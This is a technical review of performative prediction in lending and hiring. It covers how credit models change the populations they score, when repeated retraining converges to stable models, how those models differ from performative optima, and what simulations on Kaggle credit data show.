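# Performative prediction and repeated retraining in lending and hiring: models that change the people they score

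## How a model's decisions change the data it learns from

Performative prediction is the study, within machine learning, of predictions that change what they predict. Credit scoring is the standard example. A bank trains a model on past loans to estimate the chance that an applicant will default (fail to repay). It charges applicants with high estimates a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes their repayments harder to meet, so they become more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) introduce the subject with this example in *Performative Prediction*, and observe that the bank's estimates do not match the outcomes once the bank acts on them. The extra defaults then become part of the data that the bank uses to train its next model.

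Lenders and employers usually deal with shifting data by retraining. They collect the newest records, fit a new model and replace the old one. Repeated retraining may eventually settle on a stable model, but that model can still be a bad one for the lender or for the people it scores. Most of what researchers know about whether retraining settles, and whether the result is good, comes from theory and simulation, in which they must specify in advance how people will react.

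Economists discussed this problem long before anyone trained a credit model. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a published forecast can still come true so long as outcomes respond to it without sudden jumps. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts this history. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the idea into machine learning in 2020, in the first version of *Performative Prediction*.

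### Four routes into the next dataset

The interest rate is only one of the ways in which a decision can end up in later training data.

People can change their features, the recorded facts that a model takes as input. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an applicant who opens several credit lines because the score counts them in her favour, though they make her no better able to repay. A change made to get a better decision is a strategic response. Some strategic responses are real improvements, as when a student meets a college's published requirements by learning the material, and these are hard to distinguish from changes in the features alone. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops and criticise many of them for modelling a change in people's true qualifications where the authors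 seem to mean only a change in the recorded features. Features also change without any strategy, as when a borrower's credit score rises after repayment or falls after a default.

Decisions can change outcomes directly, as the interest rate does when it makes the bank's prediction self-fulfilling. Predictions can also be self-negating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that use a model to flag patients likely to return soon after discharge; flagged patients get follow-up care, which prevents their return. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest that the bank could perhaps fix its problem by predicting default separately for each interest rate it might charge. They see no comparably easy fix when customers rearrange their finances to suit the model, because the correlations in the historical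 data then no longer hold.

A decision also affects who applies next time. If a group is refused often in one round, fewer of its members may apply in the next, and Pagan and colleagues warn that in extreme cases the group can disappear from the pool. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) uses a simplified lending market that assumes safer borrowers are more sensitive to cost, so higher rates drive them away and leave a pool that is riskier on average, even if no individual's risk changes.

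Finally, a lender sees repayment only from people who got a loan, and an employer sees the work only of people it hired. This problem is known as selective labels, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) brings it into the framework. Refusals can therefore change the recorded data even if the population stays the same.

One lending rule can cause all of these effects at once, and the raw data will not show which are occurring. Suppose defaults rise after a bank raises its rates. The higher rates may have pushed people into default, or the safest customers may have gone elsewhere. Lowering rates would make a given borrower safer only if the first explanation is correct, though under the second it might bring the safe customers back. Fybish and Susnjak draw a related distinction between covariate shift, where the mix of features changes but their relation to the outcome does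 not, and concept shift, where that relation changes. A bank that mistakes one for the other will draw the wrong conclusion about its prices even if it retrains on the right data.

### The framework and its terms

A predictive model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, and θ stands for all of them together (and, for short, for the model). Each person supplies a data point z = (x, y), with features x, such as income and past payments, and an outcome y, such as default. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how far off model θ is for that person. The ordinary risk of a model on a population D is its average loss there:

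Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D.

Standard machine learning treats the population D as fixed and looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest risk. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the population data that result from deploying the model with parameters θ. The map covers both features and outcomes. It does not specify a mechanism, so it can represent strategic responses as well as the effects of a very high interest rate.

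The map is still an idealisation. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, it treats the population as reacting to each model as though it were the first one deployed. In practice, borrowers who defaulted last year still have that default on their record when they apply this year, whichever model the bank now uses. The map also leaves out every cause of change except the model, such as a recession. The bank does not normally know the map, but it can deploy one model at a time and observe the resulting data.

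The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

The parameters now enter twice, through the loss and through the population. Decoupled risk pulls the two apart. It is the average loss of one model, θ, on the data produced by deploying another, φ:

DPR(φ, θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(φ).

Performative risk is the special case PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). Repeated risk minimisation, or RRM, is the formal version of retraining. Deploy a model θₜ, collect the data, fit the best model to them, deploy that, and go round again:

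θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises DPR(θₜ, θ).

This too is idealised, since it supposes that the bank has enough data to know D(θₜ) exactly. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns it unchanged:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises DPR(θ_PS, θ).

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises PR(θ).

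If people do not respond to the model, D(θ) is the same for every θ, and the stable model and the optimum are both the ordinary best fit. Otherwise they generally differ. The optimum's performative risk is by definition no higher than the stable model's, but the optimum is much harder to recognise. A bank can check whether its model is stable by refitting it on data it already has and seeing whether the same model results. To confirm that a model is optimal, it would need to know how applicants would have reacted to every model it never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point give no evidence against the model, even where a better one exists.

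Retraining reaches a stable model if the population reacts weakly enough, but in general there may be no stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, connect this with decisions that depend on a cut-off. There may also be several stable models. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the response curve they assume, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate once readers had reacted. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the last one brought about, it ends at 10 per cent from any start below 60 and at 90 per cent from any start above. Both end points are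 perfectly accurate, but depositors would prefer the lower risk of a run.

### Three group fairness criteria

Work on lending and hiring often adds a requirement about groups, such as racial groups or men and women. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay or perform well be accepted at the same rate in every group. Predictive parity requires that people who receive the same prediction have good outcomes at the same rate in every group.

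Equal opportunity and demographic parity can have very different effects on a lender's profit. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which introduced equal opportunity, includes a calculation on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. In one scenario, a lender keeps 92.8 per cent of the maximum profit under equal opportunity and 69.8 per cent under demographic parity. The calculation treats the scores and repayment behaviour as fixed, but in a performative setting the lender's decisions may change both.

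The criteria also respond differently when a group's repayment rate changes. Suppose 70 per cent of the people in each of two groups would repay, and a lender accepts 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. The lender accepts 62 per cent of each group, and about 90 per cent of those it accepts repay, so demographic parity, predictive parity and equal opportunity all hold. If higher interest rates then reduce the share who would repay to 50 per cent in one group, and the lender still tells repayers from defaulters as well as before, it accepts 50 per cent of that group, and 80 per cent of those it accepts repay. Demographic parity and predictive parity now fail, although the lender has not changed its rule. Equal opportunity still holds because the lender accepts 80 per cent of would-be repayers in each group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability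 Shift* (2026) analyses this kind of drift in general and traces it to whether a criterion depends on the share of good outcomes in the group.

### A biased coin

The difference between a stable model and an optimum is easiest to see in an example that Perdomo and colleagues call a biased coin flip, with one feature and one parameter. The feature X is +1 or −1. To keep lending in view, let +1 stand for a strong credit file and −1 for a weak one, and let Y = 1 mean that the borrower repays. The chance of repayment is

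P(Y = 1) = 1/2 + μX + εθX.

The number μ, between 0 and 1/2, measures how informative the credit file is by itself. The number ε measures the strength of the performative effect. The further the bank's score is from 1/2, the further the borrower's real chance moves in the same direction. Keeping ε below 1/2 − μ ensures that the chance stays between 0 and 1. The bank predicts 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error, (Y − 1/2 − θX)². The score's effect on the borrower's chance is an assumption, in a form chosen to keep the algebra short. Nobody has measured this effect in a loan market.

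Suppose the bank has deployed a model φ and now tries out a model θ on the resulting data. Expanding the square gives

(Y − 1/2)² − 2θX(Y − 1/2) + θ²X².

The opening term is always 1/4, because Y is 0 or 1, and X² is always 1. The average of X(Y − 1/2) is μ + εφ, from the formula for the chance of repayment. So the decoupled risk is

DPR(φ, θ) = 1/4 + θ² − 2θ(μ + εφ).

Retraining minimises this over θ while φ stays put. The derivative, 2θ − 2(μ + εφ), is zero at θ = μ + εφ, and the retraining rule is therefore θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. A stable model has to satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which gives

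θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε).

To get the performative risk, set φ equal to θ:

PR(θ) = 1/4 + (1 − 2ε)θ² − 2μθ.

Its derivative, 2(1 − 2ε)θ − 2μ, is zero at

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

The solutions differ only by the extra 2 in the denominator. Someone who retrains fits the model to the borrowers' chances as if they were fixed, whereas finding the optimum requires accounting for how a change in θ also changes those chances.

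With μ = ε = 0.2, a bank that starts by scoring everyone 1/2 (θ = 0) gets θ = 0.2 from its first fitted model. Further retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and so on towards 0.25, with each round reducing the remaining gap to a fifth of its previous size. Retraining never reaches the optimum, which is θ = 1/3.

| Model | θ | Prediction for X = −1 | True chance for X = −1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
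| First fit | 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.260 | 0.1940 |
| After one retraining | 0.24 | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.1886 |
| Stable model | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.1833 |

At the stable point, the bank tells weak-file borrowers that they have a 25 per cent chance of repaying, and 25 per cent of them repay. The model is calibrated, meaning that among people who receive a given prediction, the outcome occurs at the predicted rate. The model at the optimum has a lower average loss but is not calibrated, because it predicts that 16.7 per cent of the same borrowers will repay and 23.3 per cent do.

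Under squared error, the average loss for a borrower whose true chance of repaying is p equals p(1 − p), the uncertainty that no forecast can remove, plus the square of the gap between p and the prediction. For the stable model the gap is zero, so the loss is just the uncertainty, 0.1875. At the optimum the gap adds 0.0044, but the uncertainty falls to 0.1789 because the borrowers' chances have moved away from 1/2. Weak-file borrowers repay 23.3 per cent of the time, down from 25 under the stable model, and strong-file borrowers 76.7 per cent, up from 75. The bank's loss is therefore lower even though its predictions are less accurate, and the difference between the two kinds of borrower is wider.

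Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering performative risk learning (fitting the population as it stands) and steering (moving the population to where the loss is lower). The coin example shows why a bank that keeps retraining would not find steering by chance. If the bank tests the optimum on data from the stable model, its loss is 0.1944, worse than the 0.1875 of the model already in use, and any ordinary validation would reject it. The optimum's loss falls by 0.0111, to 0.1833, only after the bank deploys it and the data shift in response.

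The pull also exists when predictions are not self-fulfilling. If ε is −0.2, a low score helps the borrower, perhaps because it comes with advice. The stable model then correctly gives weak-file borrowers a 33.3 per cent chance of repaying. The optimum gives them 35.7 per cent, while their true chance falls to 32.9 per cent. Because the bank overstates their prospects, they get less help, and their outcomes become slightly easier to predict. The effect is small at these values, but it is uncomfortable because it leaves borrowers worse off.

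Oesterheld and colleagues show that the inaccuracy in the coin example is typical. They study forecasts under strictly proper scoring rules, such as squared error, which make an honest forecast the best one when forecasts do not influence outcomes. Once they do, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate, under fairly mild conditions on how outcomes respond. For squared error, they also show that the inaccuracy is at most the strength of the response times the forecast's distance from an even split over the outcomes. The coin example meets this bound exactly, since the gap between 23.3 and 16.7 per cent is 0.067, or 0.2 times 0.333. In 948 randomly generated linear responses with five possible outcomes, the average inaccuracy was 0.100, though real populations may not respond like random matrices.

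Calibrated forecasts can still perform badly, so calibration is not necessarily the safer goal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example with no features, in which the true chance of the outcome is the forecast plus 0.01 if the forecast is at most 0.5, and the forecast minus 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number barely above it is calibrated to any desired precision. Yet the loss is about 1/4, the highest possible in this example, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. The performative optima are the extreme forecasts, 0 and 1. If the outcome is repayment, 1 per cent of borrowers repay when the forecast is 0 and 99 per cent repay when it is 1, so both forecasts have a performative risk of 0.01.

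## A simulated credit scorer: when repeated retraining settles

In the biased coin example, each round of retraining closed most of the remaining gap to the stable model. Retraining a credit model with many features may not settle this way. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles under a certain condition. They also simulated a lender, using real loan records and an assumed rule for how applicants respond to the model.

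### Applicants who shift their features

The records come from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset from a Kaggle competition. Perdomo and colleagues selected 18,357 of them so that the two outcomes were roughly balanced, with defaults making up 45 per cent. Here y = 1 means default, not repayment as in the coin example, so a high score is bad for the applicant. Each record has ten features, rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Applicants can alter three of them: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real-estate loans they hold. The other seven, which include age and monthly income, are fixed.

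The bank fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score θ·x, and converts the score into a probability of default. The bank chooses the weights that minimise the average logistic loss plus a penalty, (γ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. Penalties like this usually keep a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty also provides the strong convexity that the theory requires.

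Each applicant wants a low score but finds it costly to change her file. Let the subscript S pick out the three alterable features. The applicant chooses new values x′ to maximise

−θ_S·x′_S − ‖x′_S − x_S‖²/(2ε).

The left-hand term is her utility, which falls in proportion to her score. The other term is the cost, which grows with the square of the distance she moves. At the maximum the derivative is zero:

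−θ_S − (x′_S − x_S)/ε = 0, so x′_S = x_S − εθ_S.

Applicants reduce features that raise their predicted risk, and they reduce a feature more when its weight is larger. A large ε means that features are easy to change. These changes do not affect the outcome y, so they are pure gaming. For example, an applicant who closes a credit line is no more likely to repay than before.

This rule gives a complete distribution map. The data for model θ are the original records with their three alterable features shifted by −εθ_S and their outcomes unchanged. The simulator is part of the WhyNot software package. Applicants return to their original features before responding to each new model, unless the user turns on a memory option. The set-up is a case of strategic classification, a game in which the bank moves first and the applicants react. The performative optimum is then the Stackelberg equilibrium,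 the best choice for a first mover who foresees the reaction.

The simulation models applicants rather crudely. Their utility keeps rising as the score falls, so they all change their files by the same amount in the same direction, whether they are certain of approval or on the borderline. The simulation also allows the number of open credit lines to become negative.

### The convergence theorem

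Sensitivity, ε, needs a way to measure how far apart two populations are. Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, also known as the Wasserstein-1 distance. Think of each population as a pile of earth spread over the possible data points. The distance between two piles is the smallest average distance over which someone would have to carry the earth to turn one pile into the other. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if

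W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′.

In the credit simulation, the ε in the applicants' cost function is also a valid sensitivity. A record moves to x_S − εθ_S under model θ and to x_S − εθ′_S under model θ′, and these points are ε‖θ_S − θ′_S‖ apart. Moving every record directly from one position to the other therefore gives an average distance of at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The remaining constants describe the loss. If it is γ-strongly convex, it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)‖θ‖². If it is β-smooth, its gradient (the vector of its slopes with respect to the parameters) changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data. The theorem states that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated risk minimisation converges to it from any starting point, with

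‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

Mathematicians call this a linear rate, meaning that every round shrinks the gap by at least a fixed factor.

The proof compares retraining after two different deployments, θ and θ′. Let a be the model the bank gets by retraining after θ, and b the model it gets after θ′. Let F(φ) = DPR(θ, φ) be the loss of a model φ on the data that θ produces, and H(φ) = DPR(θ′, φ) its loss on the data that θ′ produces. Then a minimises F and b minimises H.

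Because F is strongly convex and a is its lowest point, F slopes upwards at b in the direction away from a, and the slope is steeper the further b is from a:

(b − a)·∇F(b) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².

But b is the best fit to the other population, so a small step from b towards a cannot reduce H:

(b − a)·∇H(b) ≤ 0.

Subtracting gives

(b − a)·(∇F(b) − ∇H(b)) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².

The two gradients on the left are averages of the same quantity, the gradient of ℓ(z; b), over two different populations. Smoothness limits how fast this quantity can change with the data point z. Once multiplied by b − a, it changes at a rate of at most β‖b − a‖. The populations are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, and two averages of one function can differ by no more than its rate of change times the earth mover's distance. Hence

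(b − a)·(∇F(b) − ∇H(b)) ≤ β‖b − a‖ × ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Combining the last two lines and dividing by γ‖b − a‖ leaves

‖b − a‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

So if εβ/γ is below 1, retraining reduces the distance between any two models to at most εβ/γ times what it was. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then has exactly one fixed point, which is the stable model θ_PS, and repeated retraining converges to it. Setting θ′ = θ_PS shows that each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

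The argument makes no use of the reason why the data moved, only of how far they moved.

### Cases in which retraining never settles

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In their simplest example, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − θ)², and every outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. This could describe a lender that offers debt counselling whenever the predicted default risk is at least one half, if counselling always prevents default and everyone defaults without it. When the lender predicts 1, nobody defaults, so the best fit to the new data is 0. When it predicts 0, everyone defaults, and the best fit is 1. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No stable model exists, although there is a performative optimum at θ = 1/2. No finite ε can bound the change in outcomes,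 because they jump at the threshold.

Retraining can also fail to settle when responses are small if the loss is convex but not strongly convex. Take the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be y = εθ. If the bank deploys a positive θ, the outcome is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. The outcome then becomes negative, which makes θ = 1 the best fit. Retraining flips between 1 and −1 for any positive ε, however small, unless it starts at the stable model, θ = 0. A straight-line loss has no curvature to keep the best fit near its previous position, so a tiny change in the data can move it from one end of the range to the other. Loss functions with a sharp kink can cause the same flipping even if they are strongly convex.

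The threshold γ/β is exact. For squared loss, γ equals β, so the theorem requires ε < 1. If the outcome is y = 1 + εθ, retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. For ε below 1, θ settles at 1/(1 − ε). At ε = 1, θ grows by 1 every round and no stable model exists. Above 1, a stable model exists again, but retraining moves θ away from it by a larger step each round unless θ starts there.

A stable model exists under weaker conditions than are required for retraining to converge. There is always at least one if the set of possible models is closed and bounded, the loss is convex and continuous, and the distribution map has finite sensitivity. The straight-line loss meets these conditions, but retraining never reaches its stable model.

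A bank can make a merely convex loss strongly convex by adding a penalty. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, with a suitably chosen penalty, retraining converges whenever ε is below 1 and the range of models is bounded. The penalty also changes the model on which retraining settles. They show that when the response is weak (small ε), this model's performative risk exceeds the optimum's by a small amount, of order √ε.

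### How far the stable model can be from the optimum

Settling is only worth something to the bank if the stable model is reasonably good. Let L be the loss's Lipschitz constant in the data, the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in a data point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model and every performative optimum satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

Let d be the distance between the stable model and the optimum. On the stable model's own data, strong convexity makes the optimum's loss at least (γ/2)d² higher than the stable model's. When the bank deploys the optimum instead, the data move by at most εd, which can reduce the optimum's loss by at most Lεd. Since the optimum must end up at least as good as the stable model, (γ/2)d² cannot exceed Lεd, which gives the bound d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

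The bound can be much larger than the true distance. In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2 and θ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.4, nearly five times the actual distance of 0.083. In the credit simulation, the bound becomes uninformative once ε reaches γ, which is about 0.054. The logistic loss changes by at most ‖θ‖ per unit of movement in the features, so if the weight vector has length at most R, L is at most R and the bound is 2Rε/γ. When ε is at least γ, this is at least 2R, and any two weight vectors of length R or less are already within 2R of each other.

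### What happened in the simulation

Perdomo and colleagues set γ to 1000/n, where n is the number of records. They take β to be at least 2, which puts the threshold γ/β at no more than 0.027. The gradient's rate of change also grows with the size of the weights and features, so the true threshold could be lower. Perdomo and colleagues tested ε at 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. By their calculation, the theorem covers only 0.01.

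The table shows what these values mean for an applicant when the model puts an illustrative weight of 0.5 on one feature the applicant can change. The right-hand column gives the factor εβ/γ with β = 2. The theorem applies only if this factor is below 1.

| ε | Shift in the feature, in standard deviations | εβ/γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37 |
| 100 | 50 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 37,000 |

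At ε = 0.01, if β is 2, each round leaves at most 37 per cent of the gap, so five rounds leave less than 1 per cent. But applicants hardly respond at this setting. A response of half a standard deviation, which seems a reasonable guess for people trying to get a loan, is far outside the range the theorem covers. At ε = 100, the assumed response is absurdly large.

Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged when ε was too large. For ε = 80, Perdomo and colleagues recorded loss and accuracy twice in each round, after refitting and again after the applicants responded, and confirmed that logistic loss was a good proxy for accuracy. They then reran the simulation with only two features, both alterable, to plot the model's whole path. In this version, retraining ended close to the performative optimum when ε was small and oscillated when ε was large.

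The oscillation may arise from how applicants respond to the weights. If the model puts large weights on the alterable features, everyone changes those features a lot. The same weights then give nearly everyone a low risk, although 45 per cent still default, so the next fit has to reduce the weights. Applicants then have little reason to alter their files, and large weights fit the data better again.

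This depends on a detail of the model, however. Perdomo and colleagues write the objective with a penalty on every weight and no separate constant. Suppose the bank adds a constant c to the score and leaves it out of the penalty. If applicants respond to a model φ, the score that a model θ assigns them becomes

θ·x − εθ_S·φ_S + c.

The middle term is the same for every applicant, so the bank can cancel it by raising c. Refitting then returns the same weights as on the original records, and c stops changing after at most two exact refits. Retraining therefore settles for every ε, including 1,000. The settled model is also the performative optimum, and it gives each applicant the prediction she would have had if nobody had altered anything. Altering her features has still lowered each applicant's utility by ε‖θ_S‖²/2. The simulated instability is therefore weak evidence about real lenders unless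 real applicants differ in how much they respond, which they surely do, or the bank's model cannot absorb a common shift.

A heavier penalty can also force convergence, but it may leave the model of little use. The proof uses β only for changes in the data, so if β stays at 2, meeting the condition at ε = 100 requires a γ above 200. On the original records, a penalty of that size holds each weight to about 0.0025 or less, and the model is stable because it barely distinguishes one applicant from another.

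A bank may also update its model gradually. In repeated gradient descent, it takes one small step downhill on the current loss after each deployment instead of fitting the best model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges too, but their proof requires a stricter limit on ε. In the simulation that limit is below 0.007, which excludes all four tested values. The results still followed the same pattern as full retraining, only more slowly. Perdomo and colleagues tracked full retraining for about 60 rounds and gradient descent for about 3,000.

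With a finite sample, retraining gets within a chosen distance of the stable model and, with high probability, stays there, if ε is below half the usual threshold and the samples are large enough. The required sample size grows in proportion to (1/distance)ᵐ, where m is the number of features plus one for the outcome. In the credit data m is 11, so halving the distance multiplies the required sample by 2,048. This is a worst-case guarantee that assumes almost nothing about the shape of the data, so a real lender might need far fewer records.

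### Populations with a memory, and people who respond to predictions

In late 2020, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, gave the population a memory by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next population depends on both the current model and the previous population. A stable point is now a pair, consisting of a model and a population that no longer changes under it. If the response to the model and the dependence on the past both have sensitivity ε, retraining converges when

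ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β.

For squared loss, this means ε < 1/2 instead of the original ε < 1. A counterexample shows why the stricter limit is necessary. Suppose all outcomes equal 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so each round multiplies the gap between successive outcomes by 2ε. When γ/β is as small as in the credit simulation, the two limits are almost the same, with the stricter one at about 0.0265 and the original at about 0.027.

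Brown and colleagues added memory to the credit simulation in two ways. In one version, 70 per cent of the population reflects the response to the new model and 30 per cent is carried over from the previous round. In the other, one group responds at once, a second responds one round late and a third responds two rounds late. Retraining settled faster for smaller ε and went into repeating cycles for large ε. Delay probably makes cycles more likely, because the bank is fitting its model to outdated reactions. But the two-feature run by Perdomo and colleagues oscillated without any memory, although Brown and colleagues present cycles as absent from the memoryless simulation.

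The original theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's parameters, which does not hold for neural networks. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, point out that applicants react to predictions rather than to the parameters behind them, so two networks with different weights but identical predictions should produce the same population. They make the distribution map depend on the prediction function and require the loss to be strongly convex only in the prediction, as squared error is for any network.

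In exchange, the result for neural networks requires a stricter measure of how the population moves, the χ² divergence. This compares how common each type of data point is under two models, and it is infinite if one model produces types that the other never does. The paper gives an example in which retraining alternates between two models forever if the earth mover's distance is used instead. Applicants who all shift by −εθ_S generally fail the stricter requirement, because two models that shift a finite set of records by different amounts produce different data points, which makes the divergence infinite. The result for neural networks therefore applies to a different kind of response and does not extend the original simulation.

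Their own credit simulation uses a response called resample-if-rejected. The model predicts f(x) for an applicant with features x, and the bank rejects her with probability f(x) + δ. If rejected, she replaces her alterable features with those of a randomly chosen record. Predictions lie between 0 and 1 − δ. For squared error, the guaranteed factor per round is (1 − δ)/δ if averages of permitted prediction functions are also permitted, and twice that for neural networks. A network is therefore guaranteed to settle, at least near a stable model, only if δ exceeds 2/3.

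The simulated lending market is strange because, with δ = 0.7, even the safest applicant faces a 70 per cent chance of rejection, and most of the reshuffling would happen whatever the model predicted. Mofakhami and colleagues trained a small network with six hidden units on the Kaggle data and found that repeated retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts. They interpret the stable network as relying less on the alterable features, since random replacement has weakened the link between those features and default. The simulation shows that retraining a neural network can settle, though in a setting where the model's influence is weak.

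### Older data and applicants who do not respond

Perdomo and colleagues' version of retraining uses only the newest data. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that, under the original assumptions, this procedure can have no better general guarantee than the factor εβ/γ. The squared-loss example above suggests this, because its gap shrinks by exactly that factor. More usefully, they also show that a bank can sometimes do better by keeping old data.

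They also study retraining on weighted mixtures of the datasets from earlier rounds. The mixtures affect how retraining reaches stable models, but not which models are stable. In a version of the framework where people respond to predictions, averaging the last two datasets extends the guarantee to responses whose factor per round is about 15 per cent above the limit for ordinary retraining. They prove that no mixture can guarantee a factor below εβ/(2γ) under the original assumptions, so old data can at best halve the factor.

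Averaging old data with new can dampen overshooting, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that a higher prediction θ lowers the outcome y, with y = 1 − 1.1θ and squared loss. Ordinary retraining from 0 gives 1, −0.1, 1.11, −0.22, with ever wider swings. If the bank instead fits the average of the last two datasets, the sequence after 0 and 1 runs 0.45, 0.20, 0.64, 0.54, 0.35 and converges to the stable model at 0.48. But if the prediction is self-fulfilling, with y = 1 + 1.1θ, the same averaging slows the model's growth without stopping it.

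Khorsandi and colleagues tested the idea on the Kaggle data with resample-if-rejected applicants, averaging over 500 runs. They measured how much a deployed model's loss changed when applicants responded to it. Training on two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change, especially in the early rounds, and longer histories reduced it further, but by less. Lenders that train on several years of loans may therefore get some stability without intending it.

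People who ignore the model have a similar steadying effect. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, assume that a share 1 − α of the data responds to the model and a share α comes from a population that does not. If α is constant, the condition for convergence becomes

ε < γ/((1 − α)β).

If nine in ten applicants do not respond, the threshold is ten times as high. In the original credit simulation, it would rise from 0.027 to 0.27, which is still below the setting at which applicants shift a feature by half a standard deviation. Lee and Zrnic also show that gradient descent with suitable steps converges under the same condition, so updating gradually does not require the stricter limit in the original analysis.

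The unresponsive share may drift for outside reasons, such as a recession. The stable model then moves from round to round, and retraining can only follow it. Lee and Zrnic add up, over all rounds, how much the deployed model's performative risk exceeds that of the current stable model. The total is at most a constant times the initial gap plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore keeps up well when the unresponsive share changes slowly, but not when it changes abruptly, because the newest data are then less useful for predicting the next round.

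An experiment on a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, again with simulated gaming, illustrates this. A larger unresponsive share brought retraining closer to the stable model when the outside population stayed fixed, but moved it further away when that population changed at random every round. A bank that sees its model change at every retraining therefore cannot conclude that applicants are gaming it, since drift in the population alone can produce the same pattern.

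### When the model's influence is strong

All of these results limit how strongly the population as a whole may respond. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows a response of any strength but assumes a particular form for it. If the bank deploys a prediction function h, the average outcome among people with features x is

E[Y | x] = a·s(x) + b·h(x).

Here s(x) is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, a is the strength of that signal, and b is the strength of the feedback. The biased coin has this form if we subtract 1/2 from outcomes and predictions, with μ in place of a and ε in place of b. The mix of applicants may change in any way, as long as no type appears or disappears, because the best prediction for each x depends only on the average outcome at that x.

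Suppose that the bank minimises squared error plus a penalty λ times the squared prediction. Each retraining then gives

hₜ₊₁ = (a·s + b·hₜ)/(1 + λ).

The gap to the fixed point changes by a factor of b/(1 + λ) each round, so retraining settles whenever 1 + λ is larger than |b|. The fixed point is a·s/(1 + λ − b). However strong the positive feedback is, the bank can make retraining settle by choosing a large enough λ, and the predictions end up proportional to the stable signal.

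The penalty can make the predictions settle, but at the wrong level. With a = 1, b = 3 and outcomes measured as departures from an average, the predictions roughly triple every round if there is no penalty. With λ = 6 they settle at s/4, but the actual average outcome is s + 3s/4, which is seven times the prediction. The bank can use this model to rank applicants by risk, but it can't use the predictions as they stand to set an interest rate, which depends on the level of the risk.

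Hardt shows that the bank can work out b from two successive retrainings, since each change in the predictions is b/(1 + λ) times the one before. The bank can then calculate the stable model for the loss without a penalty, a·s/(1 − b), and switch to it directly. This advice is risky when b is above 1. With a = 1 and b = 3, the formula gives −s/2. If the bank deploys that model, the average outcome is s − 3s/2 = −s/2, so every prediction is correct on average. But the model ranks applicants in the reverse order of the stable signal, and its influence on their outcomes makes the average outcomes follow that reversed ranking.

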